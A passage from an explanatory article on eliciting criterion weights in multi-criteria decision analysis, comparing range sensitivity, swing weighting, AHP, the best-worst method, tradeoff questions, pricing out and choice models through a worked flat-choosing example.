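Weights can also be wrong when the index is high, because the index measures only whether a person's answers over two ranges agree, and both could be wrong in the same way. Fischer found that tradeoff questions, which did best on the index, produced a higher weight for the most important criterion than the other two methods did.

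Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, extended the comparison to the pairwise judgments of the analytic hierarchy process. Lin used a bottom-up version, in which people evaluate the options before weighting the criteria and so should already have the ranges in mind. Even so, the weights from this method and from direct ratio weighting were significantly less sensitive to range than those from swing weighting and tradeoff questions. This suggests that it won't be enough for an assistant to show the user some flats and then ask what is important.

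### Ignoring the range, or having another one in mind

People may simply give much the same answer whatever the range is, or they may be answering a different question from the one asked. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that people can rank criteria without seeing any options because they already have a plausible set of options in mind. On this view, someone who says that rent matters more than commuting is thinking of rents and commutes in their city, so a landlord cutting one rent by $300 gives them no reason to change their answer.

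If a user says how important each attribute is before the ranges are fixed, an assistant could still use the answers if it knew what range the user had in mind. But if people ignore ranges altogether, they don't have one in mind.

Some evidence supports using a plausible range rather than only the range of the options on offer. Monat asked 42 people to rate two restaurants from 0 to 10, and 88% said they had compared them with other restaurants they knew. In a similar test with cars, 93% drew on cars outside the choice. These results show that people use a wider context to score options, but not that they use the same context to weight criteria.

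Von Nitzsch and Weber came closer to testing the weights themselves. They found that weights elicited over a range that people found intuitive were no better than weights elicited over other ranges. Monat objects that Von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people for the best and worst levels they could imagine, so the "intuitive" ranges still depended on the options at hand.

Other evidence is hard to explain by saying that people assume a plausible range. Baron describes a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips in which people said how much they would pay for car safety devices. They offered only 20% more for a device that reduced the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000, even though the question stated the amount and didn't mention importance. People may find such small risks hard to picture, which is less of a problem with minutes and dollars. Still,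 the result suggests that removing the word "importance" won't make every answer sensitive to the amounts.

### Wide ranges that stay fixed

Monat bases a different method on the plausible range. In his terms, a local range runs from the worst to the best option on the list, while a global range comes from the person's experience or imagination. With global ranges, the person says which price would be excellent and which terrible, and rates the importance of each criterion without looking at the current options, so the weights don't have to change whenever an option appears or disappears.

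In his main experiment, 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute considered three cars priced at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. The Saturn cost $100 more than the Cavalier, had slightly better fuel economy and style, and performed equally well. The Saturn scored higher than the Cavalier for everyone when he used global ranges, but the Cavalier scored higher for 6 of the 42 when he used local ranges and swing weights. Two thirds of the participants preferred rating importance to swing weighting, and many found rating importance less confusing. A similar test with televisions showed a larger difference between the methods, while one with electric guitars showed almost none.

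Monat counts the preference for the Cavalier as an error, but some people might reasonably prefer $100 to one mile per gallon and one point for style. The weights are better evidence of error. Where the two methods disagreed, the median swing weight for price was 0.33, nearly the same as the importance rating of 0.36, although the swing was only $200. Where they agreed, the swing weight was 0.11. Some participants seem to have answered the swing question with their usual importance rating.

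A drawback of global ranges is that the exchange rate depends on what the user imagines. Suppose a user gives rent a weight of 0.5 and commute 0.3, and has in mind rents from $1,000 to $3,000 and commutes from 10 to 90 minutes. A minute less commuting is then worth (0.3/80) ÷ (0.5/2,000) = $15 in rent. If the user names $5,000 as a terrible rent instead of $3,000 and keeps the same weights, it is worth $30. Such differences are realistic, since Monat's participants named worst car prices ranging from $22,000 to $60,000. These ranges also go out of date. One of Monat's colleagues considered 40 cents a terrible price for a gallon of petrol in 1973, but $4 by 2009.

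The method is accurate only if the importance ratings refer to the endpoints that people name, and Monat leaves testing this to future work. Until someone does, an assistant that uses global ranges should at least convert the result into an exchange rate and ask the user whether $15 a minute sounds right.

### Whether the exchange rate itself moves

In the cases so far, the weights should change with the range, and the exchange rate should stay the same. Baron's reason is that what people want from time and money depends on what happens to them, not on which options they considered. A tenant in Flat B will travel for 20 minutes whether or not the search also turned up a flat an hour away.

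He allows two exceptions. A range can affect how people feel about an outcome, as when a prize disappoints because it wasn't the biggest one. A range can also inform people, as when a newcomer who doesn't know whether $1,700 is a high rent learns from the other rents.

People sometimes behave as this argument requires. When Jane Beattie and Baron inferred exchange rates from ratings of whole options, the rates generally stayed the same as the ranges changed, except on unfamiliar measures such as exam grades. A stable exchange rate is consistent with the additive model because it means that the weights changed in proportion to the ranges. Monat nonetheless lists this study among those showing insensitivity to range.

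Barbara Mellers and Alan Cooke later found that ranges did affect such ratings, even for something as familiar as an apartment's distance from campus. In a later experiment of Baron's own, 53 people compared savings in money with savings in travel time. Their answers implied that an hour was worth about $16 when they compared $10 off a CD player with an hour of travel, and about $24 when they compared $20 off with half an hour. For a television at three times the price, with the savings tripled too, the figures were $26 and $56. The value a person places on an hour should not depend on what they are buying.

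These purchases were hypothetical, but Somerville (2022) found a similar effect in real buying in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*. According to the supplement, 150 participants each made 18 choices between a better version of a product, a cheaper version and neither. The products included speakers, coffee and chocolates, and each choice had a small chance of becoming a real purchase. When the better version was already too expensive to appeal, raising its price further made people more likely to buy the cheaper one instead of nothing. The wider price range seems to have made the cheaper version's price look small. On average, adding an apparently irrelevant option raised what participants would pay by about 17%.

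Somerville's model weights each dollar by the price range raised to a power γ. If γ is 0, the range has no effect. The estimate was −0.31, so doubling the price range reduces each dollar's weight by about 19%. If γ were −1, the change from the worst price to the best would matter equally however wide the range was, the same pattern as an index of 0.

If flat-hunters reacted to rents as these shoppers did to prices, the rent cut on Flat B would make each dollar matter 24% more, and the price of a minute would fall from $9 to about $7.26. A user who reported this change exactly would have an index of about 0.76, close to the best that Fischer found for tradeoff questions. Some of the apparent reporting error may therefore be a real change in how people choose. But this change could hardly explain the 0.12 for direct weighting, and people may not respond to the rent on a year's lease as they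 do to the price of a box of chocolates.

The effect can also go the other way. In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) had 1,603 people rank four work contracts, with a one in ten chance of having to carry one out. Two contracts were the same for everyone and paid £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images or £2.70 for 12. The other two widened either the range of pay or the range of work. With only these two criteria, the range made almost no difference. The smaller job was preferred by 47% of people when the range of pay was wider and 48% when the range of work was wider.

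When every contract included two more kinds of task, 43% of people preferred the job with less counting and less pay if the range of work was wide, but only 31% did if the range of pay was wide. A wide range of pay now led people to put more weight on pay. A bonus for deciding within 30 seconds had a similar effect even with only two criteria. Choosing a flat usually involves more than two criteria, so Somerville's result may not predict even the direction of the shift.

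Even the exchange rate may therefore depend somewhat on what else is on offer. Baron's argument is still a good reason to look for one stable rate, because the user will live with the chosen flat long after the other listings have gone. But the assistant should treat $9 as an estimate. A fall to $7.26 would not change the recommendation of Flat B after the rent cut, but a shift of that size could decide between two closely matched flats.

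### Setting the ranges in practice

An assistant should find the real options before it asks for any weights. It can first remove flats that break a hard limit, since a $4,000 penthouse would stretch the rent range even though the user couldn't choose it. Leaving it off the list shown to the user may also help, because Somerville's results suggest that seeing the penthouse could make $2,000 look cheap. The reason to search first is that the ranges in the questions then match the ranges in the scores. None of these experiments tested whether searching first leads to better recommendations.

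The assistant should then name both ends of each range in the question, such as "rent down from $2,000 to $1,400" and "commute down from 60 minutes to 20". This step has the best support, because both Fischer and Lin found that comparing such changes produces weights that are more sensitive to the ranges than rating importance does. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's experiment, giving students a table of options and telling them to consider the ranges was not enough to make their weights reflect the ranges. These experiments used questionnaires, so they don't show whether the advantage is as large in conversation with an assistant.

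When a range shrinks, the assistant should recompute the weights instead of asking for them again. The easiest way is to store the exchange rates, $9 and $8, and calculate the weights from the current list. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe a precedent for recomputing weights in Otway and Edwards's study of nuclear waste disposal. Experts had given weights for much wider ranges than the actual sites covered, and the analysts converted them with the formula. The students' poor revisions suggest that asking again would often add errors. But that experiment used the formula as the standard of correctness, so it can't show that people would be happier with the recomputed choice.

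When a new option widens a range, recomputing the weights is riskier. Suppose a new flat has a 90-minute commute, and the original ranges for rent and floor area still apply. The formula changes the weights to 0.41, 0.43 and 0.16, but it assumes that each minute between 60 and 90 is also worth $9, which the user has never said. The assistant should ask how much extra rent the user would pay to cut the commute from 90 minutes to 60. An answer near $270 a month fits the existing rate. If the answer is $450, long commutes are worse for this user than the straight line implies, and the assistant needs to redraw the value scale before it scores the new flat.

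## The questions that can be asked, and how each yields weights

Once the ranges are fixed, the assistant asks the user questions and converts the answers into weights. The examples here use the three original flats, with rents from $1,400 to $2,000, commutes from 20 to 60 minutes and floor areas from 40 to 70 m². They assume that the user's true weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for floor area, and that the user answers as accurately as each question allows. Real people are less consistent, and different procedures often give the same person different weights. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) found this in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, a study of 200 people who weighted criteria for nuclear waste sites.

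Several of the procedures end with the same calculation. The user gives each criterion a score sⱼ, and the assistant divides each score by the total:

wⱼ = sⱼ / Σ sₖ

Because of this division, only the ratios between the scores matter. Scores of 50, 30 and 20 give the same weights as 5, 3 and 2.

### Direct weighting

A ranking is the easiest judgment for the user to give. The assistant asks "Which matters most to you: rent, commute or floor area?" and then repeats the question for the two that remain. If the user answers rent, then commute, rent has the largest weight and floor area the smallest. The ranking doesn't show how much the weights differ, so the assistant needs one of the surrogate weight formulas to convert it into numerical weights.

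The assistant can ask the user to rate the importance of each criterion from 0 to 100. Ratings of 75 for rent, 45 for commute and 30 for floor area add up to 150, and dividing each by 150 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This calculation assumes that a criterion rated 60 matters twice as much as one rated 30. Some users may treat the scale more like school grades and answer 90, 80 and 70, meaning only that all three criteria matter and rent matters most. The weights then become 0.375, 0.333 and 0.292, which ranks Flat B above Flat A.

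The assistant can ask the user to divide 100 points among the criteria, such as rent, commute and floor area. If the user answers 50, 30 and 20, those numbers are the weights in percent. The user can give the commute more points only by taking some from rent or floor area, whereas rating each criterion separately would let them raise one rating without lowering another.

SMART, Edwards's method, builds the scores up from the bottom:

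1. The user ranks the criteria.
2. The lowest one, here floor area, gets 10 points.
3. The assistant asks how much more the next one matters. The user thinks commute matters one and a half times as much, so it gets 15.
4. The assistant continues up the list. Rent matters two and a half times as much as floor area, so it gets 25.
5. The points total 50, and dividing by 50 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Edwards started from 10 instead of 1 so that people could make fine distinctions in whole numbers. He also wanted them to check each new score against all the earlier ones. For example, giving rent 25 points implies that it matters about 1.7 times as much as commute. The user has not yet said this, so the assistant can ask whether it sounds right. Edwards expected people to revise their earlier scores as they made these checks. The number of checks grows with the number of criteria, and in a long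 list the least important criteria end up with almost no weight. He considered eight criteria plenty and fifteen too many.

All of these questions can include the ranges. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, had 407 people, most of them students, weight two to five criteria for choosing between jobs or careers. Each participant was meant to use five procedures. The questions for direct weighting and SMART gave the worst and best levels of each criterion, and participants first ranked the changes from each criterion's worst level to its best. Asked this way, SMART is close to swing weighting, except that it starts from the smallest change instead of the largest.

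### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the user imagines being stuck with a flat that is worst on everything: $2,000 a month, 60 minutes from work and 40 m². The assistant then asks:

1. "If you could change one thing to its best level, which would you change first?" The user chooses to cut the rent to $1,400, and this change gets 100 points.
2. "Which would you change next?" The user chooses to cut the commute to 20 minutes.
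3. "If the rent cut is worth 100 points, how many is the shorter commute worth?" The user says 60.
4. The same question about increasing the floor area to 70 m² gets an answer of 40.

The points total 200, so dividing each score by 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The score of 60 also means that the shorter commute is worth 60% of a $600 rent cut, which is $360 a month, or $9 per minute saved.

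Guidance for UK civil servants, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), suggests making the changes concrete by writing each one out as a hypothetical option:

| Hypothetical flat | Rent | Commute | Floor area | Points | Score in the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst on everything | $2,000 | 60 min | 40 m² | 0 | 0 |
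| Cheaper | $1,400 | 60 min | 40 m² | 100 | 0.5 |
| Closer | $2,000 | 20 min | 40 m² | 60 | 0.3 |
| Larger | $2,000 | 60 min | 70 m² | 40 | 0.2 |

Each of the last three flats is best on one criterion and worst on the other two, so its score equals the weight of that criterion, and a user who rates these flats is rating the weights. The guide recommends asking users to rank the flats before giving them points, because people who are asked again tend to give the same order but are less consistent in their points.

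With many criteria, the user can work in groups. Suppose the assistant puts commute and floor area in one group and leaves rent by itself. Within the group, the user gives the shorter commute 100 points and the extra space 67. The user then compares the highest-scoring change from each group, giving the rent cut 100 points and the shorter commute 60. The extra space gets 67% of 60, or 40, so the scores are again 100, 60 and 40. The assistant should rescale the scores to sum to 1 only at the end. If it first turned the scores within the group into 0.6 and 0.4, and the scores between groups into 0.625 and 0.375, multiplying them would give rent a weight of 0.625 instead of 0.5. The error arises because the user compared rent with the shorter commute alone, not with everything in the group.

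### Comparing every pair of criteria

The analytic hierarchy process, which T. L. Saaty developed in the early 1970s, asks about two criteria at a time: "Which of these is more important, and how much more?" The user answers on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. The even numbers are for compromises between these levels (R. W. Saaty, 1987, *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*).

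The user in the example values the rent swing about 1.67 times as much as the commute swing and 2.5 times as much as the area swing. They value the commute swing 1.5 times as much as the area swing. Rounded to whole numbers, the user's answers are 2, 3 and 2. The assistant puts these into a table where each number is how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's. The user only has to supply the numbers above the diagonal. If rent is twice as important as commute, commute must be half as important as rent, so the assistant can fill in the rest.

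| | Rent | Commute | Floor area | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.817 | 0.540 |
| Commute | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| Floor area | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.163 |

The assistant takes the geometric mean of each row, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For rent, this is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 3, or 1.817. It then divides each mean by the total of all three, 3.367, to get the weights. These weights imply about $8.25 per minute of commute, a little below the user's true $9, because the user had to round the answers. Saaty allows decimals when criteria are close in importance, and answers of 1.67, 2.5 and 1.5 would give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

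The three answers are slightly inconsistent. If rent is twice as important as commute, and commute twice as important as floor area, rent should be four times as important as floor area, but the user said three. The geometric means give a ratio of 3.3. The consistency ratio, a standard statistic for such tables, measures the size of these inconsistencies.

Saaty's own procedure uses the table's principal eigenvector instead of geometric means. Multiplying the table by this set of weights scales every weight by the same factor. The first row gives 1 × 0.540 + 2 × 0.297 + 3 × 0.163 = 1.62, which is about 3.01 times rent's weight of 0.540. The other two rows also give about 3.01 times their own weights, so these weights are the eigenvector. If the answers had been perfectly consistent, the factor would have been exactly 3, the number of criteria.

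With three criteria, the eigenvector and geometric means always give the same weights. With four or more, they can differ if the answers are inconsistent. In Saaty's example, a teenage son chooses between five colleges. He judged ambience 7 times as important as location, twice as important as reputation and 3 times as important as academics. He rated reputation and academics equal, and each 5 times as important as location. The eigenvector gives ambience a weight of 0.491, and geometric means give it 0.488. The difference is small, but researchers still disagree about which method to use. Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, argue that geometric means are easier to compute and statistically better. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026) notes that geometric means also have strong theoretical support, but that the eigenvector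 is still more popular.

In the full analytic hierarchy process, people score the options through pairwise comparisons too. Saaty's son had to make 6 comparisons between criteria and then 10 between colleges on each of the four criteria, 46 in all. An assistant could skip the comparisons between flats, since it already knows their rents, travel times and floor areas.

People often answer in words, and the weights then depend on how the analyst converts those words into numbers. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also used a "balanced" scale, on which "slightly more important" means 1.5 times as important instead of 3, and the step below it means 1.22 instead of 2. On this scale, the same answers from the user give weights of about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and Flat B would then beat Flat A.

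### The best-worst method

Comparing every pair takes 28 questions for eight criteria. The best-worst method, which Rezaei (2015) introduced in *Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method*, needs fewer:

1. The user picks the most important criterion, called the best, and the least important, called the worst.
2. The user says how many times as important the best is as each of the others, from 1 to 9.
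3. The user says how many times as important each of the others is as the worst, on the same scale.

The comparison between the best and the worst belongs to both lists, so the user makes 2n − 3 comparisons for n criteria, or 13 for eight criteria. The user in the example has three criteria, so they make three comparisons and give the same answers as before: rent is twice as important as commute and three times as important as floor area, and commute is twice as important as floor area.

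The calculation looks for the weights that fit the worst-fitting answer as closely as possible. Brunelli and Rezaei (2019), in *A multiplicative best–worst method for multi-criteria decision making*, write the original version as:

minimise, over all weights, the largest value of | aᵢⱼ − wᵢ/wⱼ |

Here aᵢⱼ is the user's answer for criteria i and j, and wᵢ/wⱼ is the ratio the weights imply. The weights must be positive and sum to 1. The calculation includes only the pairs the user compared.

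In the example, the answers of 2 and 2 are too high to fit with the 3, so the best compromise lowers both of them by some amount ξ and raises the 3 by the same amount. Since the first two ratios multiply to give the third:

(2 − ξ)² = 3 + ξ

The solution is ξ ≈ 0.21. Rent is therefore 1.79 times as important as commute, commute is 1.79 times as important as floor area, and rent is 3.21 times as important as floor area. The weights are 0.535 for rent, 0.299 for commute and 0.167 for floor area.

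This version is hard to solve when there are many criteria, and more than one set of weights can fit equally well. *Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method: Some properties and a linear model* (Rezaei, 2016) therefore proposes a simpler version that ordinary linear programming can solve, which minimises the largest value of |wᵢ − aᵢⱼwⱼ|. Here it gives weights of 0.542, 0.292 and 0.167.

Brunelli and Rezaei object that the simpler version solves a different problem and lacks a strong mathematical justification. They also think the original version measures errors wrongly, because it treats the difference between "2 times" and "3 times" as no larger than the difference between "100 times" and "101 times". They divide the answer by the implied ratio instead of subtracting one from the other. Taking logarithms turns their version into a linear programme too. For these three answers,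 it gives weights of 0.540, 0.297 and 0.163, the same as the geometric means give.

*Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) gives a psychological reason for comparing attributes with both ends of the list. People may keep their answers too close to their starting number, which is 10 in SMART and 100 in swing weighting. The best-worst method uses both a low and a high reference point, which Rezaei and colleagues hope will cancel out this tendency.

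### Tradeoff questions

All the procedures so far ask how much more one thing matters than another. A tradeoff question asks for a rent, a commute or a floor area instead. The assistant describes two flats that differ on two criteria, leaves one level blank and asks the user to fill it in so that both flats are equally good:

"At what rent would a 20-minute commute be as good as $1,400 with 60 minutes, if the flats are the same size?"

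The user answers $1,760. Since the two flats are equally good, their scores must be equal. On the straight-line scale, a rent of $1,400 has a value of 1 and a rent of $1,760 has a value of (2,000 − 1,760)/600 = 0.4. The commute has a value of 0 at 60 minutes and 1 at 20 minutes. Floor area adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out:

w_rent × 1 + w_commute × 0 = w_rent × 0.4 + w_commute × 1

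This gives w_commute = 0.6 × w_rent. The same ratio comes from dividing the extra rent by the rent range: 360/600 = 0.6.

The assistant then asks a similar question about floor area: "At what rent would 70 m² be as good as 40 m² at $1,400, if the commute is the same?" The user says $1,640, so the extra space is worth $240 and w_area = 240/600 × w_rent = 0.4 × w_rent. The three weights must sum to 1, so w_rent × (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 1. The weights are therefore 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for floor area. In general, n criteria need n − 1 such answers. The assistant can also ask about the remaining pair, commute and floor area, to check the first two answers.

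The assistant should leave blank the level of the criterion whose swing matters more, so that the user's answer stays within the range. Suppose it instead asks, "If the rent were $2,000, what commute would be as good as $1,400 with 60 minutes?" At $9 a minute, the commute would have to be 67 minutes shorter to make up for the extra $600, which is impossible because it is only 60 minutes long. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen therefore had participants rank the swings first.

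The weights from a tradeoff question also depend on the shape of the value scale. The user from the first section gives a rent of $1,700 a value of 0.7 instead of 0.5. If this user also answers $1,760, that rent has a value of 0.56, so the commute weight is 0.44 times the rent weight, not 0.6. The assistant therefore needs to know how the user values rents between $1,400 and $2,000 before it can use the answer. Swing weighting avoids this problem because it asks only about the two ends of each range.

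A tradeoff question can also change several criteria at once. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) asked MBA students to fill in the price that would make one ski trip as good as another costing $300. The trips also differed in slope quality, the chance of good snow, travel time and nightlife. For the flats, the assistant could ask, "At what rent would Flat B be as good as Flat A?" The user would say $1,880. Flat B costs $2,000, so Flat A is the better choice. This question settles the choice between the two flats, but it doesn't show how much of the extra $480 is for the commute and how much is for the space, so the assistant would have to ask again if a different flat came up.

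### Pricing out

Pricing out uses money in every tradeoff question. The assistant asks "How much more rent would you pay each month to cut your commute from 60 minutes to 20?" and "How much more would you pay for 70 m² instead of 40?" The user answers $360 and $240. The rent swing is worth $600 by definition, so the total is $1,200. Dividing each amount by that total again gives weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for size.

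An answer can be larger than the rent range. If the user would pay $700 for the shorter commute, the weight on commute is larger than the weight on rent. This works only if the rent scale continues in the same straight line past its ends and the user can imagine paying that much.

With the dollar values, the assistant can also rank the flats without calculating weights. It adds to each rent the price of everything the flat lacks compared with a flat that has a 20-minute commute and 70 m²:

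| | Rent | For the longer commute | For the missing space | Equivalent rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | $1,400 | 40 × $9 = $360 | 15 × $8 = $120 | $1,880 |
| Flat B | $2,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Flat C | $1,700 | 10 × $9 = $90 | 30 × $8 = $240 | $2,030 |

The flat with the lowest equivalent rent is best. The order is the same as in the additive model, and the $120 gap between Flats A and B is their score difference of 0.1 multiplied by the total of $1,200.

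### Choices between whole flats

The assistant can also ask the user to choose between two flats: "Would you rather have a flat at $1,400 with a 60-minute commute, or one the same size at $1,700 with a 20-minute commute?" If the user takes the second, the shorter commute is worth at least $300 to them. If the assistant then raises the second rent to $1,850 and the user switches to the first flat, the shorter commute is worth between $300 and $450, or $7.50 to $11.25 a minute.

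Each choice sets a limit on the weights instead of giving an exact value. If the user prefers option a to option b, the weights must satisfy:

Σ wᵢ[vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b)] > 0

Two choices may be enough. These two put the value of the shorter commute below the $480 threshold calculated earlier, so the assistant can recommend Flat A.

This reasoning treats every choice as certain. But people hesitate over close options, misread a number or change their minds, and one careless answer could rule out their true weights. A statistical model can allow for this by assuming that the user usually picks the option with the higher score, and does so more reliably when the gap is large:

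P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k[V(a) − V(b)]))

This is a logistic model, in which a larger k means that the user's choices follow the scores more closely. If k = 10, the user picks Flat A (0.60) over Flat B (0.50) 73% of the time, and Flat B over Flat C (0.475) only 56% of the time. If k = 50, the user picks Flat A over Flat B more than 99% of the time.

The same formula is known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. In their version, each option has a strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting a flat's strength to e^(kV) gives the logistic formula. The basic model estimates a separate strength for every option, so it can't predict choices involving a flat that has never been compared with another. If the strength depends on weighted criteria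 instead, the model can predict choices between new flats.

To find the weights, it helps to combine k and each weight into one number, bᵢ = k × wᵢ. The model then says that the log-odds of choosing a, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by b's probability, equals Σ bᵢ[vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b)]. Suppose the user could answer three questions many times with a fresh mind each time. In each question, the two flats are the same on the criterion that isn't mentioned:

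| Cheaper flat | Other flat | Picks the cheaper flat | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400, 60 min | $2,000, 20 min | 88% | 2 | b_rent − b_commute = 2 |
| $1,700, 60 min | $2,000, 20 min | 38% | −0.5 | 0.5 × b_rent − b_commute = −0.5 |
| $1,400, 40 m² | $2,000, 70 m² | 95% | 3 | b_rent − b_area = 3 |

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.5 × b_rent = 2.5, so b_rent is 5, b_commute is 3 and b_area is 2. Their sum, k, is 10, and dividing each value by k gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second question is essential because comparisons between full swings give only the differences between the three numbers. The values 15, 13 and 12 would fit the first and third rows just as well, but they would make the weights almost equal.

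No user would answer the same question a hundred times, so the assistant asks a variety of questions once each. Software then searches for the values of b that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If there are only a few answers and some set of weights fits them all perfectly, the search never settles on final values, because increasing every b in proportion keeps making the choices more probable. The usual remedy is to start with an assumption about which values are plausible, based, for example, on the weights of previous users, and adjust it using the answers.

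### Surveys of choices and ratings

Market researchers and health economists use the same idea in larger surveys called discrete choice experiments. People see sets of two or more hypothetical options and pick one from each set, sometimes with "neither" as an extra answer. With four levels each of rent, commute and floor area, there are 64 possible flats and 2,016 possible pairs, so researchers choose a small subset of the combinations and often divide it among the participants. *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare* (Németh, Molnár et al., 2019) describes this practice and cites a guideline that suggests at most 18 choices per person, to avoid boring participants.

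When people choose from more than two options, the model sets each option's probability to its strength, e^(kV), divided by the sum of all the options' strengths. With k = 10, the user would pick Flat A 60% of the time, Flat B 22% and Flat C 17%.

Conjoint analysis is an older family of methods with a different theoretical basis, although many people use the two names interchangeably. Depending on the version, people choose between whole options, rank them or rate them. Huber and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate the overall value of a ski trip from 1 to 9. If a user rates a varied set of flats like this, a regression can find the weights whose scores best match the ratings.

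Németh and colleagues note that both kinds of survey typically produce one set of weights for a whole sample, often of several hundred people. An assistant could use these as a starting assumption about a new user. To get one person's weights from choices, it could use a method such as PAPRIKA, in which software picks pairs for that person to compare and skips those whose answer it can already infer. If the user prefers a first flat to a second, and the second to a third, the software doesn't need to ask about the first and the third. It also skips pairs in which one flat dominates the other.

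### What each procedure asks and yields

The table's question counts for ratings, the analytic hierarchy process, and a combination of SMART and swing weighting come from Németh and colleagues. The other counts follow from the steps above. A "pick" means naming one criterion, which is easier than giving a number.

| Procedure | What the user does | What it yields | Questions for n criteria | For 8 criteria |
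|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Puts the criteria in order | An order, which a formula can turn into surrogate weights | n − 1 picks | 7 |
| Rating | Scores each criterion from 0 to 100 | Weights | n | 8 |
| Sharing out points | Divides 100 points among the criteria | Weights | 1, with n numbers in the answer | 1 |
| SMART | Ranks the criteria, then scores them upwards from 10 | Weights | 2(n − 1) | 14 |
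| Swing weighting | Ranks the worst-to-best changes, then scores them downwards from 100 | Weights | 2(n − 1) | 14 |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Compares every pair of criteria on a scale from 1 to 9 | Weights, and a measure of inconsistency | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Best-worst method | Compares the top and bottom criteria with all the others | Weights, and the size of the worst misfit | 2 picks and 2n − 3 comparisons | 15 |
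| Tradeoff questions | Fills in a level that makes two options equally good | Exchange rates, and weights if the value scales are known | 1 pick and n − 1 amounts | 8 |
| Pricing out | Says how much money each change is worth | Dollar values and weights | n − 1 | 7 |
| Choice questions | Picks one of two or more whole options | Limits on the weights, or estimates from many choices | No fixed number | Often up to 18 in surveys |

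## How much the procedure changes the weights

Real people rarely answer as consistently as the user in the previous section. Rezaei and colleagues cite a participant in an experiment by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen who scored the same three criteria 100, 90 and 70 in swing weighting, but 40, 20 and 10 in SMART. If those criteria were rent, commute and floor area, the two sets of scores would lead to different flats:

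| | Weights | Price of a minute | Price of a square metre | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | $7.50 | $5 | **0.643** | 0.429 |
| Swing weighting | 0.385, 0.346, 0.269 | $13.50 | $14 | 0.519 | **0.615** |

The criteria rank in the same order both times, but the price of a minute almost doubles. When the same person gives different weights because the questions are asked differently, this is called procedure dependence.

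### Comparing procedures on the same criteria

In their study of nuclear waste sites, Borcherding and colleagues compared ratio weighting (which is close to SMART), swing weighting, tradeoff questions and pricing out. Ratio and swing weights agreed best with each other. Weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other procedure, and Huber and colleagues report that price was ten times as important under pricing out as under the other three.

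Borcherding and colleagues also compared the participants' weights with weights from managers at the US Department of Energy. The weights from pricing out came closest, which is evidence against dismissing that procedure as faulty. They concluded that ratio and swing weighting were of doubtful use, even though the two agreed with each other. They recommended combining pricing out with tradeoff questions, which had to be asked carefully and interactively because they had produced the least consistent answers.

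The managers knew more about the problem than the participants did, but their weights could also have depended on how they were asked. If analysts had asked the managers to put money values on the criteria, for instance, agreement between their weights and those from pricing out would be little evidence that pricing out is accurate.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked each participant to name three jobs or careers relevant to them, choose their own criteria, and weight these by five procedures in random order. For 69% of participants, the same job came first under all five procedures, and 56% got the same complete ranking. So even with only three options, nearly a third of participants would have received different advice from at least one procedure. The agreement may also be slightly overstated, because people completed all five procedures in one sitting of about half an hour. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen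 suspect that in direct weighting many reused the numbers they had just given.

The weights differed more than the rankings. People using the usual scale of the analytic hierarchy process judged their top criterion about 3.8 times as important as the next one, on average. With swing weighting, the average was between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the group. Direct weighting and tradeoff questions gave similar ratios to swing weighting, and SMART gave slightly higher ones. If the two criteria were the swings in rent and commute, a ratio of 3.8 would make a minute of commuting worth about $4, and a ratio of 1.4 would make it worth almost $11.

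Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen traced these differences to the numbers people tended to choose in each procedure. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, as did 44% in SMART. Hardly anyone went above 100 in SMART or below 10 in swing weighting, although both procedures allow it. A typical person might score two criteria 100 and 80, then give a third 50. The ratio of the highest score to the lowest then rises from 1.25 to 2 just because the list is longer.

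In the analytic hierarchy process, "strongly more important" counted as a ratio of 5 for some participants and 2.33 for others, yet the two groups picked it about equally often (22% and 18% of answers). Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people mostly use the numbers to express the order of their criteria. Each procedure then converts that order into weights differently.

Participants were also about equally satisfied with the results of all the procedures when they saw the final scores of their jobs without being told which procedure had produced them.

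### Testing people who know the right answer

None of these experiments can show which procedure is most accurate, because nobody knows what the participants' true weights were. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by giving participants the weights. They asked 80 MBA students to imagine working for a company that sells ski holidays and to judge trips by the company's values instead of their own. A bar chart showed how much the company valued each level of five criteria. The most important criterion had a weight of 36% and the least important 9%.

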